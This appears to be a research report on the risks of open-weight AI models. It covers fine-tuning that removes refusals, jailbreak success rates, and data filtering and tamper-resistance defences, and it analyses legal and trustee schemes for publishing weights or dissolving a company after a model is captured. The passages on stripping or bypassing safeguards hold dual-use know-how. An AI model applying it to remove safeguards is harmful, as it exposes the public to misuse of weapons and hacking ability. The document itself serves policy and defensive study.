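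Refusal training does stay in the weights, but further training can reverse it and leave the model's knowledge intact. A model acquires most of its knowledge in pre-training. Refusal training comes later, uses far fewer examples, and mostly changes whether the model will answer, not what it knows. By November 2025, Casper could find about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people had altered to remove their safeguards. Someone using one of these models doesn't need to know how to retrain it.

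*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) adds that even retraining for harmless purposes can weaken a model's safeguards. It concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can only increase the effort required.

Some published models are easy to misuse without retraining. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. If those safeguards included the filters on Anthropic's service, part of Claude's advantage would disappear once its weights were public.

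Testers without Anthropic's commercial interest had found similar weaknesses in the previous model, GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the potentially harmful hacking and biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI called GLM-5.2's safeguards mixed and found that they allowed help with developing exploits.

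### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Data filtering has lasted best so far. Before training, the developer uses software to remove documents on a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons, from the training data. An attacker who wants help with that subject then has to train the model on it, which is harder than extracting information the model already contains.

In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, including Casper, tested this by training several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text with material on biological threats removed. They then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, which resisted for up to 10,000 steps. A step is one adjustment of the weights using a small batch of examples. Casper estimates this is about a tenfold improvement over earlier methods, which modify a model after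 pre-training.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training, but it also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models did no worse on unrelated subjects.

A model that never learned a subject can still use a text about it. A filtered model could answer questions about biological threats when the researchers supplied a text containing the answer, such as a textbook or scientific paper. A search engine might make up for missing knowledge in the same way. But the model might search badly, as human novices do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

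Ten thousand training steps may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds. Casper and colleagues note that an attack of thousands of steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining a model hundreds of times larger would cost much more. The attacker would also need suitable training text, but nobody knows how hard that is to get.

Casper and colleagues conclude from several experiments that filtering works best when the developer removes material on a whole field of science or engineering. It has done badly on narrow scientific topics, and it does not reliably produce lasting refusals. Its effectiveness against hacking is especially uncertain because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

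OpenAI filtered the training data for gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in 2025, but its researchers found that the filter had not worked. A developer may discover such a failure only at the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again. Larger models may need stricter filtering, because they learn more from the few dangerous documents the filter misses. They might also work out some dangerous facts from harmless text.

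### Training a model to resist alteration

Developers can also try to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. In machine unlearning, they train it further until it no longer seems to know the subject. In tamper-resistant training, they often simulate attacks by retraining the model for a harmful purpose, then adjust the weights so that such retraining achieves less.

These methods have done much worse than filtering. Casper and colleagues report that even leading methods have repeatedly failed within dozens of steps of hostile retraining. The inventors of a defence often say that it withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred steps. One step can use many examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks. However, inventors tend to prepare a defence for a narrow range of attacks, and a different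 attack may defeat it.

The safeguards that last longer usually make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. Some kinds of unlearning stopped a model from using dangerous text that a user supplied, which filtering alone could not do. But retraining removed that protection too, and Casper and colleagues knew of no defence that withstood both retraining and user-supplied text.

Developers could also teach the model false information about dangerous procedures, so that it gives wrong instructions. So far, models trained this way have not reliably repeated the false information when researchers ask about the subject in new ways, and the training can cause errors on related subjects.

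### Keeping risky knowledge in a separable part

Modular training confines what a model learns about a dangerous subject to a reserved set of weights, which the developer can later delete. When the training program reaches a document labelled as covering that subject, it adjusts only those weights. Deleting them should remove most of the model's knowledge of the subject and little else.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues tested a version of this in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025). They trained a small model on English Wikipedia, with biology standing in for a dangerous subject, and then deleted the weights reserved for biology. Retraining the model to recover its knowledge of biology took seven times as many steps as it did after a standard unlearning method. Modular training also worked better than filtering when some of the labels were wrong. If a biology article is unlabelled, a filter leaves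 it in the training text and the whole model learns from it, whereas in the modular model the reserved weights tended to pick up much of that knowledge even without the label.

The model had about 250 million parameters, roughly one ten-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so the result may not hold for the models that worry people. The developer also has to choose the subjects before training, and a user can still supply the reduced model with a textbook.

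Modular training could be particularly useful for a release policy because a single training run produces both a complete model and a reduced one. The developer could publish the reduced model and offer the complete one to vetted biologists through a hosted service. Anyone who stole the complete model would still get the capabilities left out of the published one.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

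Moonshot tried data removal on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. The model had become steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws during the later stages of training. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training text and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which the model practises tasks and the training program reinforces what works. Moonshot removed the security material from both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

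Moonshot measured how much it had cut Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills by giving two versions of the model recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with three attempts to turn each flaw into a working exploit. The version trained without the removal step solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

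Without the removal, K3.1 Pro would have gained about 57 points over its predecessor. The removal took away 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The rest probably came from better programming and more persistence on long tasks, which supports the worry that developers can't easily separate hacking from programming.

Moonshot's comparison is a weak test of filtering in general, though. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with more training, so it started with whatever K3 had already learned about security, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered their data before training began. The comparison also does not show how quickly someone could restore the lost 9.5 points by retraining the published model.

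Moonshot said that it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do, which is a more modest aim than making the model harmless. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the same tasks. The unfiltered K3.1 Pro would have beaten that score, but the released version solved 81%. If the test is a fair guide, the removal kept the marginal risk low, although 81% is still a high score for a model that anyone can download.

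Moonshot had reduced what Kimi K3.1 Pro knew about hacking, but the model could still attack simulated networks in later tests by AISI, the British government's institute. In December, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reported that it did about as well on three new networks as Mythos 5, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations. Neither model completed the hardest network. Moonshot had not made K3.1 Pro unwilling to help with hacking, and it refused none of the tasks, so the testers did not need to jailbreak or alter it. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) put the cost of each successful attack at about $42.

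### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since safeguards may not last, a developer can instead test how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, whose release it delayed in July 2025 for more safety testing. Its researchers trained a copy of the model, as a capable attacker might, to be as good as possible at hacking and at tasks related to biological threats.

This copy did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below the "high" danger level in its safety framework. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI published gpt-oss in August.

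As a release condition, the test allows publication only if a determined attempt to make the model dangerous leaves it below a set level of danger and not far ahead of models people can already download. The condition wisely doesn't rely on the model refusing harmful requests. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its guardrails have since appeared.

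They also criticise the test as a basis for release. The baseline for comparison with other models rises with each release. OpenAI's fixed danger level avoids that problem as long as the company doesn't change it. But OpenAI wrote the framework, ran the test and made the decision. Outside experts reviewed its methods but could not stop the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

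In March 2026 Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. Thinking Machines has since published one for its Inkling models. The results of these tests can also go out of date. OpenAI's attempt was demanding because it had more skill and computing power than most attackers, but people may later find ways to get more capability out of the same weights.

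### Planned release and emergency publication

OpenAI and Moonshot intended to publish their models and could prepare them before anyone downloaded the weights. The developer of a closed model has less reason to prepare its model this way, because its filters and monitoring already protect the service and some of its customers need the dangerous knowledge. If Anthropic had filtered the hacking ability out of the model that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, it could not have offered Mythos 5 to defenders.

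Some closed models may already be partly prepared for publication, since Anthropic has experimented with filtering weapons material from training data. But a developer that had done nothing before its safeguards failed would have few options. It could add refusal training or unlearning fairly quickly, but others could quickly undo either. Filtering would require training a new model, which takes months. A worst-case test might take weeks, and for a model in the red zone it would probably confirm that publication was dangerous.

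Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3 for two weeks, but the model's safeguards still failed in most of Anthropic's tests, which shows how little a short preparation period can achieve. A company responding to a theft would have less warning and would be working on a model it had never meant to release.

Casper and colleagues discuss a halfway measure called split deployment, in which users download most of a model while the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers so that it can still monitor use or cut it off. However, attackers can easily reconstruct a small missing portion, at least in small models, and constant communication with the server slows the model down. Split deployment also requires the servers to stay online, so it would not fit a policy that requires the company to dissolve.

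Better safeguards would also weaken the case for emergency publication. Suppose thieves steal a model with exceptional hacking ability, and the developer publishes a version without that ability. The release is safer, but defenders still lack the hacking ability that the thieves have. In the earlier condition, the safeguard lowers both c, the monthly harm from publication, and G, the harm that publication would avert.

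The two effects separate when the public needs one ability and must not have another, as with the model that is strong in both hacking and biology. If the developer had filtered out the most dangerous biology from the start, it could publish the model's hacking ability to help defenders without giving everyone as much help with biological weapons. Biology is also where filtering has worked best. Moonshot's experience suggests that a model that knows biology but can't hack would be much harder to build.

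A developer that seriously meant to publish after a failure would therefore have to prepare every powerful model as if it would be published. It would filter the biology data before training and run a worst-case test before using the model, so that it had an estimate of c before any safeguard failed. The developer would have to do this work even if its safeguards never failed, and the filtering would make the model less useful to medical researchers. A company that promised to publish but skipped this work would be releasing a model without having measured its worst uses.

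## Whether a promise to publish or dissolve can be made binding

Even if a developer has prepared a model for emergency publication, its promise to publish deters a thief or an ambitious executive only if they believe it. But once someone has captured the model, deterrence has failed, and publishing may only add to the harm. A developer that cares about the public then has good reason to break its promise, and anyone planning a capture can predict this.

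The promise can still be worth making. Suppose that a capture does 100 units of harm and has a 10% chance of happening each year, for an expected harm of 10 units a year. A promise that people believe cuts the chance to 4%. Publishing after a capture adds 20 units of harm, bringing the total for each capture to 120, but the expected harm falls to 4.8. If false alarms also lead to publication in 3% of years and do 30 units of harm each time, the expected harm is 5.7, which is still lower than without the promise, even though keeping the promise adds harm every time. If nobody believes the promise and the developer keeps it anyway, the expected harm rises to 12.9.

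A similar problem arises between states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to destroy them. It could stake its reputation, or something valuable held by another party, on keeping its word. It could also make itself unable to break its word, which they call a foreclosure guarantee. They see two general weaknesses in penalties. A party that becomes far more powerful may stop caring about the penalty, and its intentions may change when its leaders do.

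Both weaknesses apply to an AI company. A penalty that worries executives today might not deter executives who controlled a model that could help them seize power. In that case, the promise would have to take effect without their cooperation.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic has loosened a promise that was backed by little more than its reputation. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, the company committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models' abilities advanced faster than it could put the required safety measures in place, except in extreme emergencies. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that the second version widened this exception to let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent ones.

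The company dropped the general pledge on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now lists measures that the whole industry would need to take to keep the risk low, but adds that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promises to delay in two situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** It will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
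- **All its leading competitors have strong safety measures.** It will wait until its own measures are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

Anthropic decides whether either situation applies, and it warns that it will often lack the information to know.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added that governments had been slow to act and that one company might be unable to provide some of the later safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest standard of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

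*Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) defended the revision at greater length. Karnofsky had led the work on it, and had earlier written the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments. He thinks a company should bind itself only if it can describe in advance when the promised action would clearly be right, and he has very little confidence that anyone can do this for a unilateral pause. He expects that a pause in the current political climate would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and recruit. He thinks a pause could be right in some future circumstances, and has described them in a private document, which may help the company decide but can't deter or reassure anyone else.

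Critics replied that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who contrasted the new flexibility with "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did to resist the Sirens. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Karnofsky published his defence, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the old policy did bind them to a mast. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with announcing the change before it had to break the pledge, but he thought that people had relied on the promise and that breaking it would make later agreements harder to reach.

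Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but outsiders had good reason to take the pledge as firm. Evan Hubinger had answered an earlier critic by pointing to the bold text on the policy's second page about when the company would pause. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable, but that Anthropic should still be held accountable for having promised it.

Williams and Freund, of the research centre GovAI, had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. They preferred an honest account of the company's limits to a pledge it would not keep, but they worried that it was now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. PauseAI's *The Anthropic saga exposes AI's regulatory black hole* argues that the episode proved voluntary commitments are worthless and that only binding regulation will work.

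Anthropic dropped the pledge even though conditions were fairly easy. A pause is reversible, and Anthropic said it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful rivals moved ahead. Keeping a promise to give away its best model or close would require a far greater sacrifice. The board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors, and the company need only publish the new version by the day it takes effect. If the same document contained a promise to publish weights, the board could remove it on the day the company was due to act on it.

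In April, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Mills reported in Axios in November that the company had also delayed pre-training a recent model to improve security. A company can therefore pause or delay its work without a binding promise, but others cannot count on it to do so.

### Legal devices for a company that might destroy itself

A company could instead write the promise into its legal structure. The forum user who asked whether an AI company could bind itself to self-destruct if its models took the lead considered several ways to do this, but thought probably none would work. A company that promised to close after a safeguard failure would face much the same obstacles.

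The simplest device is a clause in the company's charter. The forum user expected the board to vote it away, and judges to allow this if the shareholders agreed, even if the charter forbade it. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, protects such a clause somewhat better than the user expected. A board can't change the charter alone, because the holders of a majority of the voting shares must also approve. The charter can require a larger majority, or give one class of shares a veto, so founders could make the clause very hard to remove. But it can still be removed if everyone with a vote agrees, and those voters would lose the most money by keeping it.

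Both companies are public benefit corporations. That status would protect directors who decided to close the company, but it doesn't oblige them to close it. Only shareholders, not the people the promise was meant to protect, can sue to enforce the balance between profit and public purpose. Those shareholders must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less.

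A nonprofit owner could enforce the promise, but its board could also decide not to. State attorneys general supervise charities and can intervene if a board abandons the charity's purpose, as California and Delaware did when OpenAI restructured. But an attorney general might well conclude that releasing a dangerous model served no charitable purpose.

The forum user thought a government would probably block any device that destroyed weights or chips, especially if it left creditors unpaid. Creditors have some legal support, since courts can reverse many transfers that leave a company unable to pay its debts. Courts cannot reverse the publication of weights, so creditors would try to stop it beforehand. The company could instead promise to hand its value to the creditors, but it could later escape that promise by renegotiating the debt.

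Judges may also distrust a clause that destroys the shareholders' investment. In 2010 a Delaware court struck down a takeover defence that the controlling owners of Craigslist, a classified advertising site, had adopted to protect its community culture. The court held that a for-profit company could not openly reject the aim of making money for its shareholders. A public benefit corporation with a self-destruct clause in its original charter would be in a better position, because investors would have known about the clause when they bought their shares.

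The forum user thought one arrangement might hold up in court. The company would issue about 90% of its shares, without votes, to a trusted critic of AI development. If the trigger occurred, the shares would gain votes, giving the critic control. A judge would probably allow this, because the critic had owned the shares all along. But the critic would have a financial incentive, worth billions of dollars, to let the company carry on, and could make a deal with the board even before the trigger.

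Anthropic's trust avoids that conflict because its trustees have no financial stake in the company. However, when Anthropic set up the trust in 2023, it allowed a large enough majority of shareholders to change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

### The Qt agreement

The software company Trolltech used a better method in 1998, when it gave away the right to publish Qt before anything had gone wrong. Qt, which Trolltech originally owned, is a toolkit for building windows, menus and buttons, and the volunteers who make KDE, a desktop for Linux computers, depend on it. The Qt Company's *Why do you have an agreement with KDE about your licensing?* explains that KDE wanted to be sure it could keep using Qt if Trolltech went bankrupt or was bought by another company. Trolltech and KDE's legal body therefore created the KDE Free Qt Foundation.

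The latest version of their arrangement is the KDE Free Qt Foundation's *Software License Agreement* (2015). The company grants the foundation a permanent, irrevocable licence to publish Qt on very permissive terms, and the grant automatically covers each new free release. In return, the foundation promises to use the licence only in certain cases, such as when the company goes 12 months without an important free release, or sells a version for 12 months without offering a free edition. The foundation must also give at least three months' notice, and it can't proceed if the company fixes the problem in that time.

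The company has already given its permission and cannot take it back, so the arrangement doesn't rely on it to keep a promise when the trigger occurs. Selling Qt wouldn't free the company from the agreement, because any buyer of the copyrights must first accept it. The agreement has remained in force as Qt passed through Nokia and Digia to its present owner. If the company obstructs the foundation, a court can order it to comply rather than only award money. KDE and the company each appoint two of the foundation's voting board members, and KDE's members decide ties.

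In January 2020 the company restricted its long-term support releases to paying customers, according to ifrOSS's *QT, KDE and Corona (maybe)*. That April, one of KDE's representatives on the foundation reported that the company was considering delaying every new release for free users by 12 months, the longest the agreement allows. The company denied having such a plan. KDE e.V.'s *Changes in Qt offering and the KDE Free Qt Foundation* (2020) reminded users that the foundation could publish Qt itself if the trigger occurred. The foundation does not appear to have needed to do so. The agreement seems to have worked, although it may also have shown the company exactly how far it could restrict free releases without triggering publication.

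The trigger would not publish anything automatically. *Changes to Qt offering* (Terrier, 2020) quotes the developer Thiago Macieira, who pointed out that the foundation could give the code to a single company instead of to everyone. An AI developer that wanted the public to get its model would have to make publication mandatory.

An AI developer could copy much of this agreement. It could grant an independent body the right to publish its weights, and require any buyer of the company to respect that right. But the foundation needs only permission, because Qt's owner already publishes the code, whereas a body publishing secret weights would also need a copy of them. If the developer also copied the notice period, which gives Qt's owner time to correct a mistake, a disloyal executive could use that time to find and destroy the copy.

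Judges would also see the two agreements differently, because courts can refuse to enforce a contract that endangers the public. Publishing Qt harms nobody except perhaps its owner, but if a developer had described its own model as too dangerous to release, a judge might well refuse to order it published.

### Escrow and licences that open on a date

Some software customers use escrow to make sure they can get a supplier's source code, the readable instructions behind a program. The supplier leaves the code with a neutral agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the program. The customer can use the code to keep the program running but usually may not publish it. Since 1988, American bankruptcy law has let customers keep their rights under such arrangements even if the bankrupt supplier's other contracts end. Suppliers can normally dispute a release,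 in which case the agent waits for an arbitrator or a court to decide.

An agent could hold model weights in the same way. Storage would cost little, but the developer would have to deposit every powerful model, including those that only its own staff used. Escrow deposits are sometimes out of date or incomplete, so careful customers pay the agent to test them. An auditor would have to run the deposited model and check that it matched the one the company was using. The agent can then use cryptography to prove that it still has the same file, without making another copy.

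Patell and Guest warn that a powerful party might take its deposit back by force. Depositing model weights also gives thieves another copy to target. Their proposal for states avoids the risk of theft by using AI chips instead. A country could keep many of its chips abroad and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize them if it broke its word. A developer could make a similar arrangement. Losing the chips would limit what its leaders could do with a model without giving the model to anyone else, though the leaders could try to rent chips elsewhere.

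Other software companies set a date instead of relying on a trigger. Under the Business Source License, which the database company MariaDB developed, anyone may read the code, but using it in a live product may require permission. Each version becomes open source after four years at most. The licence comes with the code, so nobody has to decide anything when the date arrives.

A developer could similarly promise to publish each model three years after launch, although somebody would still have to release the file. The promise would be fairly easy to keep, because better open-weight models would probably exist by then. For the same reason, it would do little to deter anyone from capturing a new model.

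### Trustees who must agree

A single escrow agent who decides when to release the weights might make a mistake or take a bribe. The developer could instead encrypt the weights and divide the key among five trustees, so that any three could decrypt the weights together but two who combined their parts would learn nothing about the key. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for this in 1979.

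Suppose that each trustee has a 5% chance of wrongly supporting a release, and that they make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three do so is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that a release is justified, but each trustee has only a 70% chance of being available, since some may be ill, in custody or out of contact. The release fails if no more than two are available:

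0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴ + 10 × 0.7² × 0.3³ ≈ 16%

Changing the number who must agree reduces one risk and increases the other.

| Trustees who must agree | Chance of a wrongful release | Chance that a justified release fails |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 47% |

These figures are optimistic. The chance of a wrongful release applies to each false alarm, so over 20 false alarms the chance of a mistaken release under the three-trustee rule rises to about 2.3%. The chance of failure assumes that every available trustee recognises a real emergency. If only 90% of them do, a justified release fails about 27% of the time.

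Independence among the trustees matters even more. A 1% chance that a forged report convinces all five raises the risk of a wrongful release from 0.1% to about 1.1%. With a 20% chance that a government stops all five at once, a justified release fails about 33% of the time. Choosing trustees from different countries and professions would help, but they would probably still rely on the same few people inside the company for evidence.

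Requiring three of five trustees for release makes it equally hard to force and to block, because both require winning over or disabling three trustees. This is more reassuring against a company's leaders than against an intelligence service, which might find three private citizens easier to reach than the company's own security team.

### Defining the trigger

The trigger in the Qt agreement is easy to apply because anyone can see whether a company has released its software. AI developers have struggled with much simpler questions than whether someone has captured a model. Anthropic reports a "zone of ambiguity" around the danger thresholds in its old policy. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either,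 and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

People also have a reason to overlook a trigger whose consequences would hurt them. According to Williams and Freund, one argument for revising the policy was that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have to adopt expensive safeguards or pause. If the company had to dissolve, the staff assessing the evidence would be deciding whether to keep their own jobs and shares. Outsiders would therefore have to make the decision, using evidence that the company could not easily withhold.

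| Possible trigger | What trustees could check | How it could mislead them |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has stolen the weights | Whether a recovered file matches the escrowed copy | A careful thief never lets anyone see the file |
| Leaders are misusing the model | Usage records and staff testimony | Leaders may alter the records or invoke secrecy |
| A government has taken exclusive control | The text of an order or contract | The order may be classified, or courts may soon overturn it |
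| Independent auditors have lost access | Whether their signed reports keep arriving | An accident, a lawsuit or an attacker can also stop the reports |

The last trigger is a dead man's switch, which acts when someone stops sending a signal. It makes concealment harder, because executives who shut out the auditors would set it off. But it treats missing evidence as proof of capture. A safer version would respond to a missing signal only by starting an investigation or suspending the model, and would require positive evidence of capture before publication.

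The trustees would also need a standard of proof. In the earlier example, publication lowered the expected harm if the alarm had more than a 30% chance of being genuine. Trustees who followed that rule would sometimes publish a dangerous model when they thought the alarm was probably false. Few people would agree to do that, and an attacker who knew the rule would need to fake only enough evidence to raise their estimate above 30%. If the trustees demanded near certainty, they would seldom act in time against a thief or a secretive executive.

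Anthropic has given outsiders a slightly larger role in judging the company's conduct. Since April 2026, its trust has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, and the reviewers have needed the trust's approval. Reviewers cannot order the company to do anything, but the policy asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. That may be enough time to assess a slowly growing risk, but it would be too long if an executive were already using the model to seize power.

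### What a government could prevent

The trustees would also have to overcome government opposition. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* assumes that a government can change any law that stands in its way when the stakes are high enough. Existing law might be enough. In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. But the Act's main purpose is to secure supplies, so it is better suited to obtaining a model than to stopping its publication, and jhallard notes that it is still unclear how the government could have applied it to Anthropic.

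Export law is better suited to blocking a release. As the June suspension showed, the Commerce Department can send a single company an order that takes effect at once. The exemption for published technology would not cover an unpublished copy sent to a trustee abroad. A developer that wanted foreign trustees would have to send them copies before any dispute began, and might need a licence even then.

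A court could also forbid publication, at least for a time. In 1979 a US federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar information. In 2013 the State Department used export rules to make a Texas group take down its designs for a 3D-printed gun, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. Such orders work best before the first release. A trustee who defied one could go to prison, and may be unwilling to take that risk without being sure that the alarm is genuine.

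Trustees in several countries would be harder for one government to stop. But each government could pressure the trustees within its reach, and three governments acting together might unlock the model for themselves without publishing it. A developer that used foreign trustees to guard against its own government would have to trust several other governments.

A government that seizes an AI company may lose much of what it wanted. In jhallard's hypothetical example, officials force a developer to remove its model's refusals. A few senior researchers leave, the rest work more slowly, investors become nervous, and the company falls behind its rivals. Jhallard, who used to work at a leading AI company, thinks a seized model could lose its place at the frontier within three months. If officials believe this, they already have a reason not to seize the company. The threat of losing researchers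 is more credible than a promise to publish because the researchers would leave for their own reasons.

This deterrent weakens as AI takes over the research. A government that could use the captured model to build the next one would have less need of the people who had left. The deterrent would also do little to stop someone who needed the model for only a few weeks.

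## What remains after an AI company stops

If a company kept a promise to close, most of what it had used to build its models would still exist. Other companies would want its chips and customers, its staff could find new jobs within days, and its weights and user data would last until someone deleted them. The gain in public safety would depend largely on who got these resources.

### Where the assets go

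The weights are the easiest asset to destroy if the company can find every copy. Some copies may be on other companies' computers, since developers such as Anthropic sell access to their models through the big cloud providers. A business partner may also have a legal right to keep using a model. Weights that survive soon lose much of their commercial value. jhallard thinks that if a government took a model from an unwilling developer, that model could be worse within a year than what skilled hobbyists run on their own computers. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon can still do so after better models appear.

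The staff's know-how is harder to destroy. According to jhallard, AI companies have no written recipe for a leading model and depend heavily on the judgement of a few researchers. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so a rival could hire those researchers immediately. The rival might not gain their full ability, because much of it depends on the team they work in. Meta hired leading researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for tens of millions of dollars each, but by early 2026 it had not regained a place among the top American developers. Closing a company would therefore slow AI development more if its researchers scattered than if one rival hired the whole team.

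If an AI developer closed, its chips would soon be back in use. Leading developers have signed contracts for billions or tens of billions of dollars of computing power, much of it in other companies' data centres. The owners of those data centres would look for new tenants, and rival developers would be the obvious candidates. If three companies had equal numbers of chips and one closed, the other two would each have 50% more after splitting its chips equally.

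A company that pauses can keep its chips away from rivals, but it gives up that control if it dissolves. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, includes a temporary pause in which developers would use all their computing power to serve customers.

Customers would also move to rivals, perhaps ones with weaker safeguards, as a commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* pointed out. Their payments would help those rivals buy more chips, and their use of the products would provide training data for the next models.

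A working company can also influence its competitors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practices afterwards. In September he committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes Altman's reply that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei has also used his position to argue for laws requiring risk assessments and outside testing.

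Closing would end most of this influence. Former staff could still advise legislators, but they would have no new models to test and no jobs to offer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this influence has a serious drawback, because Anthropic has to keep building stronger models to maintain it, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He also notes Amodei's admission that a company can have some of this influence without being in the lead.

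### OpenAI in November 2023

The nearest test of what happens to a leading developer on the verge of collapse was a five-day crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. On 17 November the board of the company's nonprofit parent dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board replaced him and expected the company to continue, though one commenter on *A frontier AI company should shut down* remembered the dismissal as a failed attempt to close OpenAI. Closure became a real possibility only when staff and investors revolted.

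According to an open letter from employees, the board told OpenAI's executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission." This was a defensible reading of the board's duties, since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity, not to preserve a business. But the directors controlled only the business, and its employees could work elsewhere. On 20 November Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, offered jobs to Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed the letter, threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft unless the board resigned.

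Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that his company could carry on the work if OpenAI disappeared, because it had the people, the computing power, the data and the necessary rights. The board had reportedly also asked Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, and he declined. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

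If the nonprofit's board had let OpenAI collapse, much of the same work would probably have continued at Microsoft, where the board would have had no power to restrain it.

The crisis at OpenAI is weaker evidence about what would happen if employees supported a closure. The board never explained its decision in detail, so staff had little reason to side with it over a popular chief executive. Many also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Some of the employees who argued for stopping in autumn 2026 might refuse to build the same models for a rival, but a company's leaders would need to know how many would refuse before they closed it.

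### The sale of Character.AI

When a company runs out of money, a court may keep its product running. Character.AI, whose customers talk to invented characters, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that it had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors. Google had already hired its founders and part of its research team in 2024, and paid to license its technology.

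Character.AI's remaining assets included the platform and a large store of private conversations. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the conversations, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December, a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, but a court must still approve the sale. In its announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company promises that the service will keep running. User data will move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18.

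Bankruptcy sales exist to raise money for creditors, and a service with users is usually worth more than one already switched off. The lawsuits helped make Character.AI notorious but did not stop another company from buying it. The exception for minors shows that a sale can leave out an asset that would be harmful to transfer. A court could treat dangerous model weights the same way, although creditors would fight harder to keep an asset worth billions in the sale.

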